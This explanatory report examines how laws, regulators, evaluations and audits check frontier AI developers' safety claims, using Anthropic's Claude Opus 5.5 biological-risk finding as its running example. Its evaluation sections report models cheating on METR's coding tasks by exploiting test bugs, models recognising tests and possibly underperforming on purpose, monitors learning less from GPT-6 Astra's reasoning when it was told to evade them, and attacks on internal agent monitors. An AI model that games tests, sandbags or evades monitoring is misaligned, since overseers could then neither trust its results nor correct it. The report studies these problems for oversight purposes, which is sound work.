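# How laws, regulators and executive orders check whether frontier AI systems are safe

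## What a safety claim is and who can be made to prove it

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The few companies that build them usually publish test results with each release and conclude that the model, with certain protections around it, is safe enough to use. This conclusion is a safety claim, which is a statement that a model, a safeguard or a company practice keeps a named risk below a stated level. Verification means checking that statement against evidence without relying only on the developer's word, and assurance is the justified confidence that results. The European Union, the United States, the United Kingdom, China, South Korea and Japan each have some way to check developers' claims, or at least to see them. How much a government can verify depends on its legal powers and on which part of the claim it examines.

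### The claim about Claude Opus 5.5

On 22 September 2026 the US company Anthropic released the model Claude Opus 5.5 with a system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's capabilities and test results. The *System Card* (2026) sorts chemical and biological risk by two thresholds, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities.

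Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the previous model in the line, defines CB-1 and CB-2 in full. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and deploy weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It has CB-2 capabilities if a well-resourced team could use it to take a new agent from design to dissemination without recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise need.

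The CB-1 half of the claim is a conservative assumption. Anthropic wrote in July that it is hard to say with full confidence whether a model crosses this threshold, so it assumes that the model does. If that assumption is wrong, some users face unnecessary filters. The CB-2 half is a finding that a dangerous capability is absent. If that finding is wrong, the company has released a model more dangerous than it thought, so a verifier with limited time should spend most of it on CB-2.

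Four things in the claim can be true or false independently of one another: the capability, the threshold, the safeguards and the company's conduct.

In its Transparency Hub summaries, Anthropic (2026) explains that it tested the underlying model without the extra safeguards of its products, and that Opus 5.5 performed much like Claude Mythos 5.1, a restricted-access model from earlier the same month. The finding that Opus 5.5 lacks the capability relies heavily on expert red teaming, in which specialists try to draw dangerous help out of a model. They found that Opus 5.5 struggled to produce new ideas, sometimes misrepresented the scientific literature because it relied on abstracts, and made errors that users without expertise failed to notice. The same weaknesses had already kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold. The finding is therefore partly a comparison with an earlier one, and two later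 findings depend on it. Anthropic concluded that the cheaper Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 fall short of CB-2 largely because they are less capable than models it had already cleared, and it used only automated tests for Haiku's weapons-related abilities. A mistake about the strongest model would carry over to the others, which have lighter biology safeguards.

Readers can also easily overestimate how much of this outsiders have checked. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), names METR and Frontier Design as external evaluators who tested the model before release. The Hub summary uses results from METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, to support a finding about the model's ability to automate AI research. For the separate weapons finding, the summary cites unnamed expert red teamers.

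The company chooses the threshold. For AI research, Anthropic at least publishes a number. It thinks a substitute for its research staff would score 85% on an internal engineering test, and Opus 5.5 scored 55.8%. Its summary of the CB-2 finding gives no comparable number, so the result depends on what the assessors think a world-leading specialist contributes. The company can also change the wording. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a third-party record of changes to Anthropic's policy, an earlier version referred to assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", and Anthropic called the change to the present standard a clarification. The newer standard appears harder for a model to meet, since replacing the best experts is harder than helping a team of them. Findings for different models may therefore not be comparable unless Anthropic applied the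 same wording to each.

Safeguards need separate evidence, because testing a model without them doesn't show whether they work. For models it treats as CB-1, Anthropic lists classifiers that screen requests in real time, controls on who may be exempt from them, a bug bounty, rapid responses to jailbreaks (prompts that defeat the protections) and security against theft of the model. In July it judged the remaining catastrophic risk "low but still not negligible". Opus 5.5 has broader biology safeguards, which also restrict research that could be used for good or harm. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) notes that organisations whose biological research is hindered by these restrictions can apply for access through a verification programme. The safeguards therefore also depend on how well the programme vets applicants.

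The remaining claims concern conduct, meaning whether the company did what its documents describe. Anthropic reports that it ran most of the Opus 5 evaluations in-house, that it tested the final version of the model unless it says otherwise, and that it may leave out uplift trials (experiments on how much further people get with the model's help) for models that do not advance the frontier. Prompting the released model cannot confirm any of this, because the evidence is in test logs, internal messages and the memories of staff.

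### Ways of checking a claim

Five kinds of check recur in law and in company practice.

| Check | What happens | What it can confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Someone tests what a model can do, tends to do, or cannot do because of its safeguards | How one version behaved under the conditions of the test |
| Disclosure | The developer publishes a document or files it with an authority | What the developer asserts, and whether its assertions agree with each other over time |
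| Audit | A party, normally independent, compares claims, systems and practices with a stated standard, using non-public material | Whether the evidence supports the claims, and whether the company followed its own procedures |
| Inspection | Officials use a legal power to enter premises, demand records or question staff | What the records and systems contain, including material the company would not have volunteered |
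| Incident report | The developer informs an authority of a harmful event that a law or policy defines | That a particular failure happened |

An evaluation comes closest to testing the capability part of the Opus 5.5 claim, though failing to find a capability is weaker evidence than finding one. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic acknowledges current evaluations cannot identify every potential failure before release. Incident reports arrive late and cover only what someone noticed, but they can change a claim that testing had not changed. In its July card, Anthropic assessed the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour it did not intend, as very low. In August, Anthropic raised its estimate to low because disclosures about models' behaviour during cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain.

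People use the word "audit" for anything from an afternoon of prompting to a year inside a company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reserves it for rigorous third-party work that uses deep and secure access to non-public information, both to verify a developer's claims and to measure its practices against relevant standards. The paper also proposes four AI Assurance Levels to grade how much an audit still takes on trust. It recommends looking at the whole company to avoid what it calls an abstraction error, in which an assessor examines one component in isolation and draws a conclusion about the whole. An assessor would make this error by confirming Anthropic's red-team results and then declaring Opus 5.5 safe from biological misuse without looking at the filters or the exemptions. The paper also warns that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading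 within days or weeks as the system changes. Several of the co-authors work for organisations that assess AI developers, including METR, so the case for more auditing comes partly from people who would do it.

A verifier can hold a developer to two kinds of document. A safety framework is the developer's general written policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks. US state laws call it a frontier AI framework, and Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, the source of the CB thresholds. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a stated use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, comes close to one in its treatment of misalignment. Its argument there has eight numbered claims. The first is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and another is that the company's own list of threats is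 sufficient. In a section on limitations, Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. A safety case lets a critic challenge a single claim and see which other parts of the argument fail if it is wrong.

### Why publication is not enough

Most of the evidence on Opus 5.5 is public because Anthropic published it. A central question in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) was whether such publication can settle a safety claim. The report, which Governor Gavin Newsom requested in September 2024, sums up its principles as "trust but verify". Developers know the most about their own models, so under these principles policy should draw on their knowledge, require them to share it, and have independent parties check what they share.

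Bommasani and colleagues argue from history that transparency is necessary but insufficient, and that someone independent has to validate what industry says. Robust evidence that smoking causes lung cancer emerged in the 1950s. Tobacco companies confirmed the harm in their own research while paying for public statements that stressed uncertainty. Energy companies did something similar with climate change. ExxonMobil's researchers projected future warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company publicly described such projections as speculative. These cases show two failures that need different remedies. A company can withhold what it knows, which a duty to publish would address. It can also distort evidence that is already available, and a duty to publish does little about that because the company distorts the evidence through what it publishes.

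The cases show what companies can do when they profit from a product and also control the research on its dangers. They are not evidence that AI developers behave this way, and some of the results developers publish are unflattering. For instance, Anthropic reports that when it tested Opus 5.5 as an agent, without production safeguards, the model refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models evaluated. But readers of the card cannot tell whether worse results were left out. That is reason enough to verify developers' claims, whether or not anyone has lied.

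Brundage and colleagues reach the same conclusion for a different reason. Many of the details that matter for safety are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. CB-2 must be among the clearest examples. A red-team transcript detailed enough to convince a sceptic that the model fails at designing a novel weapon might be useful to somebody trying to design one. Even a fully candid developer could not safely prove the claim by publishing the transcript, so either the claim stays unverified or a trusted outsider examines the material in private.

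California has since turned the idea into law with SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes a division of labour in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while government bodies gain the power to verify. Verification is the less developed half. The study concludes that California still has to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The circle of people working on these questions is small, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the 2025 report and contributed to the 2026 study, now works at Anthropic.

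### What the law can compel

Governments use three kinds of instrument to make a developer prove a claim, and they differ in legal force.

A statute can require a private company to publish a safety framework, admit an auditor, report incidents or open its records to officials, and can penalize a company that fails to comply. These duties apply only to companies within the statute's scope. For frontier models, the scope usually depends on a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which the duty applies. US state laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and they place some duties only on large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds imperfect but necessary, and advise governments to plan for replacing the metric as well as the number. A developer can calculate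 the number of operations before the model exists, but that number is only a proxy for danger, and a fixed threshold becomes outdated. Brundage and colleagues prefer a moving definition, under which a system is at the frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art. This definition keeps pace with the field, but someone has to judge where the state of the art is.

A sector regulator also gets its powers from statute, but from one that a legislature wrote for a particular product or industry, such as medical devices or banking. A medical device regulator can demand proof from the manufacturer of a device that contains a frontier model, but it may have no authority over the company that trained the model. Regulators with broad mandates often fill gaps in the law, as Bommasani and colleagues observe, but limited jurisdiction is one of their constraints.

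An executive order is an instruction from a president or governor to the agencies of the executive branch. It can direct an agency to test models, write guidance or change what the government buys. It can bind private firms only if it rests on authority from elsewhere, normally a statute. The US Supreme Court applied this limit in 1952, when it ruled that President Truman had no power to seize the country's steel mills by order. Governor Newsom's Executive Order N-12-23 of 2023, which directed California's agencies to review their existing regulatory and enforcement powers, is typical of what an order can do without such authority. Orders are also easy to undo. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 addressed foundation models, the broad class that includes frontier models, and his successor rescinded it. Companies may still cooperate with an agency acting under an order, but verification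 then continues only while they are willing.

Where none of these instruments applies, only the courts remain, using whatever general law fits. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program that spread to between 5% and 10% of all machines on the internet within a day. Prosecutors won his conviction under a general computer-crime statute, but the weaknesses he had exploited remained. Litigation can make evidence public, as it eventually did with tobacco, but only after the harm has occurred.

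The legal label on an instrument says little about how much checking goes on under it. A statute may ask only for a published document, while a voluntary agreement may let government scientists test an unreleased model. Six questions get at the substance. The answers below are for the CB-2 finding on Opus 5.5 under Anthropic's own policy, with no law in the picture:

1. Who must prove what? Anthropic commits itself to evaluating its models against thresholds that it wrote.
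2. To whom? To its readers, and to outside testers who work with it by agreement.
3. With what access? Whatever the agreement allows. Brundage and colleagues report that such access usually comes through bespoke contracts whose terms the public rarely sees.
4. When? The card carries the date of the release, so public scrutiny could begin only once customers had the model.
5. How publicly? The conclusion and the main reasons are public. Much of the evidence on novel weapons probably never can be.
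6. With what consequence? An outsider who thinks the finding is wrong can publish an objection, but has no power to stop the release.

Law already affects whether a company can be held to some of its safety claims. Alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic keeps a Frontier Compliance Framework, which records how it meets its obligations under regimes such as California's statute and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Both documents can describe the same tests and safeguards, but Anthropic is free to revise what it promises in the policy, while a regulator may be able to hold it to what it says in the framework.

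## What a test of a model can and cannot show

Evaluations of frontier models infer danger from safer substitute tasks, because testers cannot, for example, let a model break into a working company to see whether it succeeds. Testers first state the threat and choose a proxy task that stands in for the harmful one. They then draw out the model's best performance, test it with and without its safeguards, compare it with what people can do, and infer the risk. A mistake at any step carries through to the conclusion, often without making the final number look odd.

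METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model, for two threats: that it could automate AI research, and that it could replicate itself outside human control. As a proxy, METR used a set of software tasks and measured the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long a human takes) that it completes half the time. METR estimated this at 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. It judged the model a low-risk incremental improvement, based partly on this estimate and partly on there being no risk-critical change in the model's architecture, training incentives or means of acting.

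### From the threat to the test

A useful statement of a threat specifies an actor, an outcome and the actor's resources. Anthropic's two weapons thresholds do this, whereas "cybersecurity risk" is only a subject area. A threat in a report is stated too loosely if almost any result could count for or against it. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) proposes that developers register the harm categories, the failure rates they want to detect and their decision criteria before testing, so that nobody can redefine the question after seeing the results.

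The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models by agreement with their developers, uses two kinds of proxy for cyberattacks. Capture-the-flag challenges test single skills, such as exploiting one weakness in a target system. Cyber ranges are simulated networks in which a model must chain many steps together. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of a whole corporate network, and AISI estimates that it would take a human 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it in April 2026, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

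The range had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off security alerts. AISI therefore concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but that it could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. Failures also need careful interpretation. The model did not finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which focuses on the technology that runs industrial equipment. But it got stuck in the ordinary IT part, so the failure revealed little about its ability to attack industrial systems. Readers have reason to distrust any report that draws a real-world conclusion from a task without listing how the two differ.

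### Getting the model's best performance

A model that performs badly may be incapable, or the testers may have given it poor tools, poor instructions or too little time. Elicitation means ruling out the second explanation. For models that act over many steps, it depends heavily on the budget of tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. AISI allowed 100 million tokens per attempt on its ranges, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit. Its score of three in ten therefore applies only to that budget, and an attacker who could pay for more tokens would probably do better.

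On a narrower set of tasks, AISI deliberately limits models' performance by capping each task at 2.5 million tokens, which keeps results comparable over time (*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, May 2026). Without the cap, the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon for them. A capped score is useful for following a trend but is poor evidence that a model can't do something, so a developer who cites one should say that it was capped.

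Test results also depend on which version of the model is tested. Developers save checkpoints of a model during training, and testers may get an earlier one than customers do. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, attributes some of the disagreement about Mythos Preview to differences between checkpoints. Some benchmark results came from an early internal checkpoint that was about as good at cyber tasks as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's partners received a much stronger one. When AISI tested a newer checkpoint than the one behind its April results, the model finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. Readers cannot tell how widely a result applies if the report names the model but not the checkpoint, budget and tools.

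Testers have to decide whether to leave a model's safeguards on. If they count a refusal as a failure, they will mistake a model that declines a task for one that cannot do it, so capability tests need a version that does not refuse. For its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) had access to both the final model and a version without safeguards. Tests of the safeguards themselves use the released configuration. A score reported without the configuration could come from either kind of test.

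To judge whether a score is dangerous, testers also need to know how well people do on the same tasks. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks in its narrow suite and used expert estimates for the rest. Only six of the tasks take eight hours or more, and AISI has few human timings for those. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so testers can't tell from them how much further its ability goes. Estimated human times and scores close to 100% both limit what a test can show.

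### A trial with people in a laboratory

In the most direct human comparison, one group of people uses the model and another works without it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports such a comparison, conducted with 153 novices over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone worked without human guidance in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, on five tasks that together simulate making a virus from its genetic sequence. The language models, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, had their safety classifiers turned off. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them, and the researchers had registered the main outcome measure in advance.

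That outcome was completing the three core tasks, which four of the 77 people with models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models either cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

The trial had too few successes to estimate the models' effect precisely. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. In a pooled analysis of all five tasks, which they added afterwards, they estimated that models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also tended to get further through the intermediate steps. If a developer cites the trial's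 finding of no significant difference, that finding doesn't show that models gave no help.

The participants were mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience, so they resemble the people in Anthropic's CB-1 threshold. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the result is still a poor guide to the worst case. Of the participants with models, 40% never uploaded an image for analysis, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. A more practised user might have got more out of the same models. But the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which someone working alone would have to obtain. The models date from mid-2025, so a regulator cannot use the result as direct evidence about a model released a year later.

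### What a clean result rules out

Tests of safeguards often end with no failures. If each run independently has probability *p* of failure, the chance that all *n* runs are clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance is 5%, so (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

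After 300 runs without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. A model that fails once in 10,000 runs would pass such a test 97% of the time, and it would fail about 100 times in a million uses under the same conditions. The table extends the calculation to other rates, and the numbers of runs in its third column come from Kaur.

| True failure rate | Chance that 300 runs are all clean | Clean runs needed to rule the rate out at 95% | Expected failures in a million uses |
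|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5% | 299 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 74% | 2,995 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97% | 29,956 | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.7% | 299,572 | 10 |

AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A model that passes all of them could still fail about once in 174 tries. A developer could easily print that bound beside the result, and it would be much more informative than a statement that testers observed no harmful outputs.

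Larger tests help only up to a point. Kaur takes 100,000 runs as the practical limit. By Kaur's calculation, that many runs without a failure would at least halve the odds that a model fails at a given rate rather than at half that rate, but only if the given rate is about 1.4 failures per 100,000 runs or higher. Kaur does not claim that weapons-related failures are rarer than this, since their rates are disputed and mostly unmeasured. Where failures are that rare, a developer needs evidence other than a bigger benchmark.

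The formula also assumes independent runs, which benchmarks rarely provide. Many prompts in a benchmark come from the same templates, and a model that handles one prompt will tend to handle others from the same template. If 300 prompts come in groups of 25, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, then by the approximate correction Kaur uses they carry about as much information as 88 independent prompts. The bound then rises from 1% to more than 3%.

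Readers may not be able to tell what a published count refers to. In its model card for Claude 2, an older model, Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts had produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. But it had sampled five responses to each prompt. Users receive individual responses, and Kaur points out that nobody can calculate the failure rate per response from the published figures.

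Even a large, independent sample describes only the conditions it came from. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries and found the test prompts about three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. The comparison covers only ordinary use. The test prompts may be closer to what attackers write, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

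Newer statistical methods are meant to extract more information from the same amount of testing. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) proposes that testers continue until an upper bound on the chance of a failure they have not yet seen drops below a threshold set beforehand. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely each test query is to produce the unwanted behaviour, then extrapolates from the queries most likely to produce it to the scale of deployment. Both methods require test queries that represent the ones the model will receive in deployment, which is hard to guarantee when an adversary will choose those later queries.

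Part of this arithmetic doesn't apply to skilled red teaming, because one campaign can reveal much more than one prompt. In an example from Kaur, a campaign succeeds 90% of the time against a dangerous model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. If it would instead succeed 85% of the time against the acceptable model, its failure lowers the odds by a factor of only 1.5, even though the red team is just as good at breaking dangerous models. A long campaign in which each prompt builds on the last also counts as only one trial, however many prompts it contains.

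Testers need a positive control, a model they know has the dangerous capability, to estimate how often a campaign would expose such a model. Kaur writes that developers routinely build these models and almost never report how their red teams did against them. For the CB-2 finding on Claude Opus 5.5, a true positive control may not exist, since it would have to be able to replace a world-leading specialist. Without one, it is difficult to tell how much of the experts' failure is due to the model rather than to the experts themselves.

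### What ten runs can support

Tests of long attacks are expensive, so testers usually do few runs. The exact 95% confidence interval for 3 successes in 10 is roughly 7% to 65%, and for 6 in 10 it is 26% to 88%. If the two Mythos Preview checkpoints were equally capable, a gap of three or more completed runs would occur by chance about 37% of the time. The counts on The Last Ones alone therefore don't establish that the later checkpoint was better. AISI had other evidence, most importantly three completions of Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before.

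The exact rate matters less if the claim is that a model cannot do something, because one successful run disproves that claim for the conditions of the test. Attackers can also try again, so *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), a paper on statistical certificates for AI agents, bounds the chance that an agent completes a multi-step task within a fixed number of attempts. At 30% per attempt, ten independent attempts give a 97% chance of at least one success. At 7%, the bottom of the interval, the chance is still about half. Ten failures would have been much weaker evidence that the model cannot do the task, since its success rate per attempt could still have been as high as 26%.

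### When the score depends on the marking

All of this assumes that testers can tell a success from a failure. METR had trouble doing so with GPT-5.6 Sol. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes METR's suite as having over 100 coding tasks that take humans from a few minutes to a day. METR says a model cheats when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids, and it detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same standard setup. Its estimate of Sol's time horizon depended almost entirely on how it treated those attempts.

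| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range where METR trusts its suite |

All three ways of handling cheating attempts have flaws. If METR counts an attempt as a failure, it may underestimate the ability of a model that could have solved the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that were most informative about a strong model, which is why the interval is so wide. METR does not regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. It adds that the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate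 isn't purely a property of the model.

METR nevertheless judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, would not enable fully automated AI research, and fell short of the Critical threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It relied on the long-term trend in capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared with it. The conclusion may well be right, but a reader who saw only "below Critical, according to METR" would not know that the main measurement had failed and that part of the remaining evidence came from OpenAI.

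The terms of a test also affect what it can show. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result. It also says that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

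### Tests that the model recognises

Test results carry over to real use only if the model behaves the same way in both. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured it in 12 models in *EvalDetectBench*, a project with co-authors at AISI. They collected 413 records of evaluations and 333 of real use, and asked each model in several ways which kind it was looking at. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real interaction. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect discrimination. The newest Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models each scored higher than their predecessors.

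The resulting error can make a model look safer or less safe than it is. A model may behave well because it is under test, or badly because it infers that nothing in a simulation has real consequences. In a capability test, it may deliberately underperform. Readers cannot tell from a published score which of these happened, if any.

Li and colleagues treat their figures as an upper bound, because a model that can recognize a test when asked might never consider the question unprompted. They also have to assume that the models answer honestly, which nobody has tested. The scores on the real-use records also depended partly on which model had produced those records. This accounted for 11.25% of the variation in those scores, when it should have accounted for none.

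The evidence is mixed on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, and another in which Knecht and colleagues found that when reasoning models say they are being tested, it has little effect on what they do. What a model says is also an incomplete guide to whether it recognises a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that all six models in its experiments distinguished internally between test prompts and real-use prompts, and that researchers could read this distinction from the models' activations. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which reports eight experiments on 37 open models, concludes that safety claims based on benchmarks can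 mislead unless they specify which aspect of awareness the researchers measured.

At least one outside evaluator has declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise that it was being tested. Its refusal was probably more useful to readers than a clean score would have been. Li and colleagues recommend the milder remedy of publishing a measure of this awareness next to each safety result. If a developer doesn't publish this measure, a verifier can at least ask for it.

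### Reading the model's reasoning

Testers can read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, and sometimes see that the model suspects a test or plans to cheat. METR had access to Sol's raw chain of thought. It found the model's misbehaviour oddly reassuring, because the misbehaviour was overt and OpenAI had caught and reported it, which suggests that more dangerous tendencies would also have been noticed. METR also credited OpenAI with not training against the chain of thought, since such training pushes a model to hide its intentions.

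A model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, is becoming weaker evidence of its safety. A mid-2025 paper co-written by several OpenAI researchers called this evidence valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September, reports that the company's monitors can learn less from Astra's written reasoning than from Sol's. This finding comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Both findings can be true, but the first makes the second harder to confirm, and OpenAI says auditors need methods that go beyond the chain of thought. Several experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) worried less about Astra than about the precedent, because other companies might extend the design behind it until humans cannot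 follow a model's reasoning at all.

METR warned in June that if future models show much less bad behaviour, this could mean either that they behave better or that they have learned to evade detection. METR thinks a traditional test before release cannot show which is true, because finding out requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

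## What an audit of the developer adds

Besides its flagship model, a developer has checkpoints, research models that it never releases, previews for partners, versions for particular customers, and internal tools with broader permissions than the public product. An auditor who judges the company by its flagship alone makes an abstraction error that Brundage and colleagues call portfolio blindness. Even the flagship's risk can change when the company relaxes a filter, adds a tool or sends some users' requests to a different model. Parts that are safe separately can be unsafe together, for example when software chains many tool calls around a model that refuses harmful requests in ordinary chat.

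A company may secure its public interface well but leave its stored weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) exposed. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the company's filters. According to Brundage and colleagues, thieves have taken research-related intellectual property from at least two frontier companies.

Tests of a model also reveal little about how the company uses it internally. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. In October it reported a similar exercise at OpenAI, conducted with an employee of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities in the software that is supposed to catch a misbehaving model, so no score for the model would have revealed them. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz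 discusses another internal problem, an instance of unmonitored and unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources.

Model tests also don't check the company's decisions. An auditor may want to know whether managers pressed a safety team to sign off early, or whether the company's computing records show an unannounced training run.

### Three questions that a favourable audit can confuse

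An auditor can ask whether the company followed its own policy, whether the policy is adequate, and whether the system is safe. For the CB-2 finding on Claude Opus 5.5, an auditor could largely determine from logs and interviews whether Anthropic followed its policy, but could not determine from them whether a model that greatly speeds up an expert team should already count as too dangerous, or whether the released system is safe.

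A company can comply fully with a policy that is too weak, or break a strict one without creating much danger. Compliance is the easiest of the three to audit because the company has already written the standard down. Brundage and colleagues find no generally accepted criteria detailed enough for judging whether a policy is adequate, and they note that existing regulation mostly requires companies to have a safety policy without prescribing much of its content. An auditor who thinks a policy is too weak therefore has to rely on expert judgement, which the company can dispute. Some people have proposed that governments set a maximum level of risk and let private bodies work out how to stay below it. This would give auditors a benchmark, but someone would still have to measure the risk.

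An auditor can also examine the reasoning between the evidence and the safety conclusion. METR (2026) did this for the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was that the report relied on a survey about use of the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and because earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. METR's finding doesn't show that the conclusion was false, but it does show that a company can publish a detailed argument that an informed outsider finds unconvincing.

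### An audit from start to finish

The contract first sets which risks, systems and parts of the company the auditor will examine. METR's review covered one section of one report. A scope this narrow makes the work manageable, but it can also let a company technically keep a commitment while leaving the risk that matters out of the audit. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to be free to widen the scope when they find something unexpected.

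The next step is to set criteria for what counts as sufficient evidence. Ideally, the auditor registers these in advance, as with a model test, and chooses its own measures instead of checking only those the company prefers.

Auditors can have three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, the auditor sends inputs to the model and sees its outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can examine everything, including the model's weights and internal activity. Grey-box access lies between the two. For sensitive material, the auditor may work on the company's premises or on monitored devices. OpenMined, which makes software for this purpose, has tested mutually protected evaluations with Anthropic and AISI, so far only on small systems that are not in production. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues propose that the auditor draw an adverse inference,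 as financial auditing standards allow.

The auditor then gathers evidence. For its October 2025 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk, METR received internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. The documents included an unredacted draft of a critique by Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing Team. For the February 2026 report, METR could read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions. Such material lets an auditor find inconsistencies that the public cannot see. But interview answers are still the company's own claims, and the auditor gets firmer evidence by rerunning a sample of the company's evaluations or by checking that the audited model is the one customers use.

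The findings should come with the auditor's reasoning, reservations and recommendations, in enough detail for another auditor with the same access to reach a similar result. The company then sees a draft and may correct factual errors and supply evidence the auditor missed, but it should not negotiate the conclusions. Outsiders may not be able to tell a correction from a softened conclusion, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to record the company's objections and how they handled each one.

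When the report is published, the board and relevant executives receive the full version, and sometimes a regulator does too. The public may get only a summary, with the auditor's statement that the summary is fair. Readers should look for what the auditor requested but did not receive, because redactions can remove the evidence for a conclusion as well as trade secrets.

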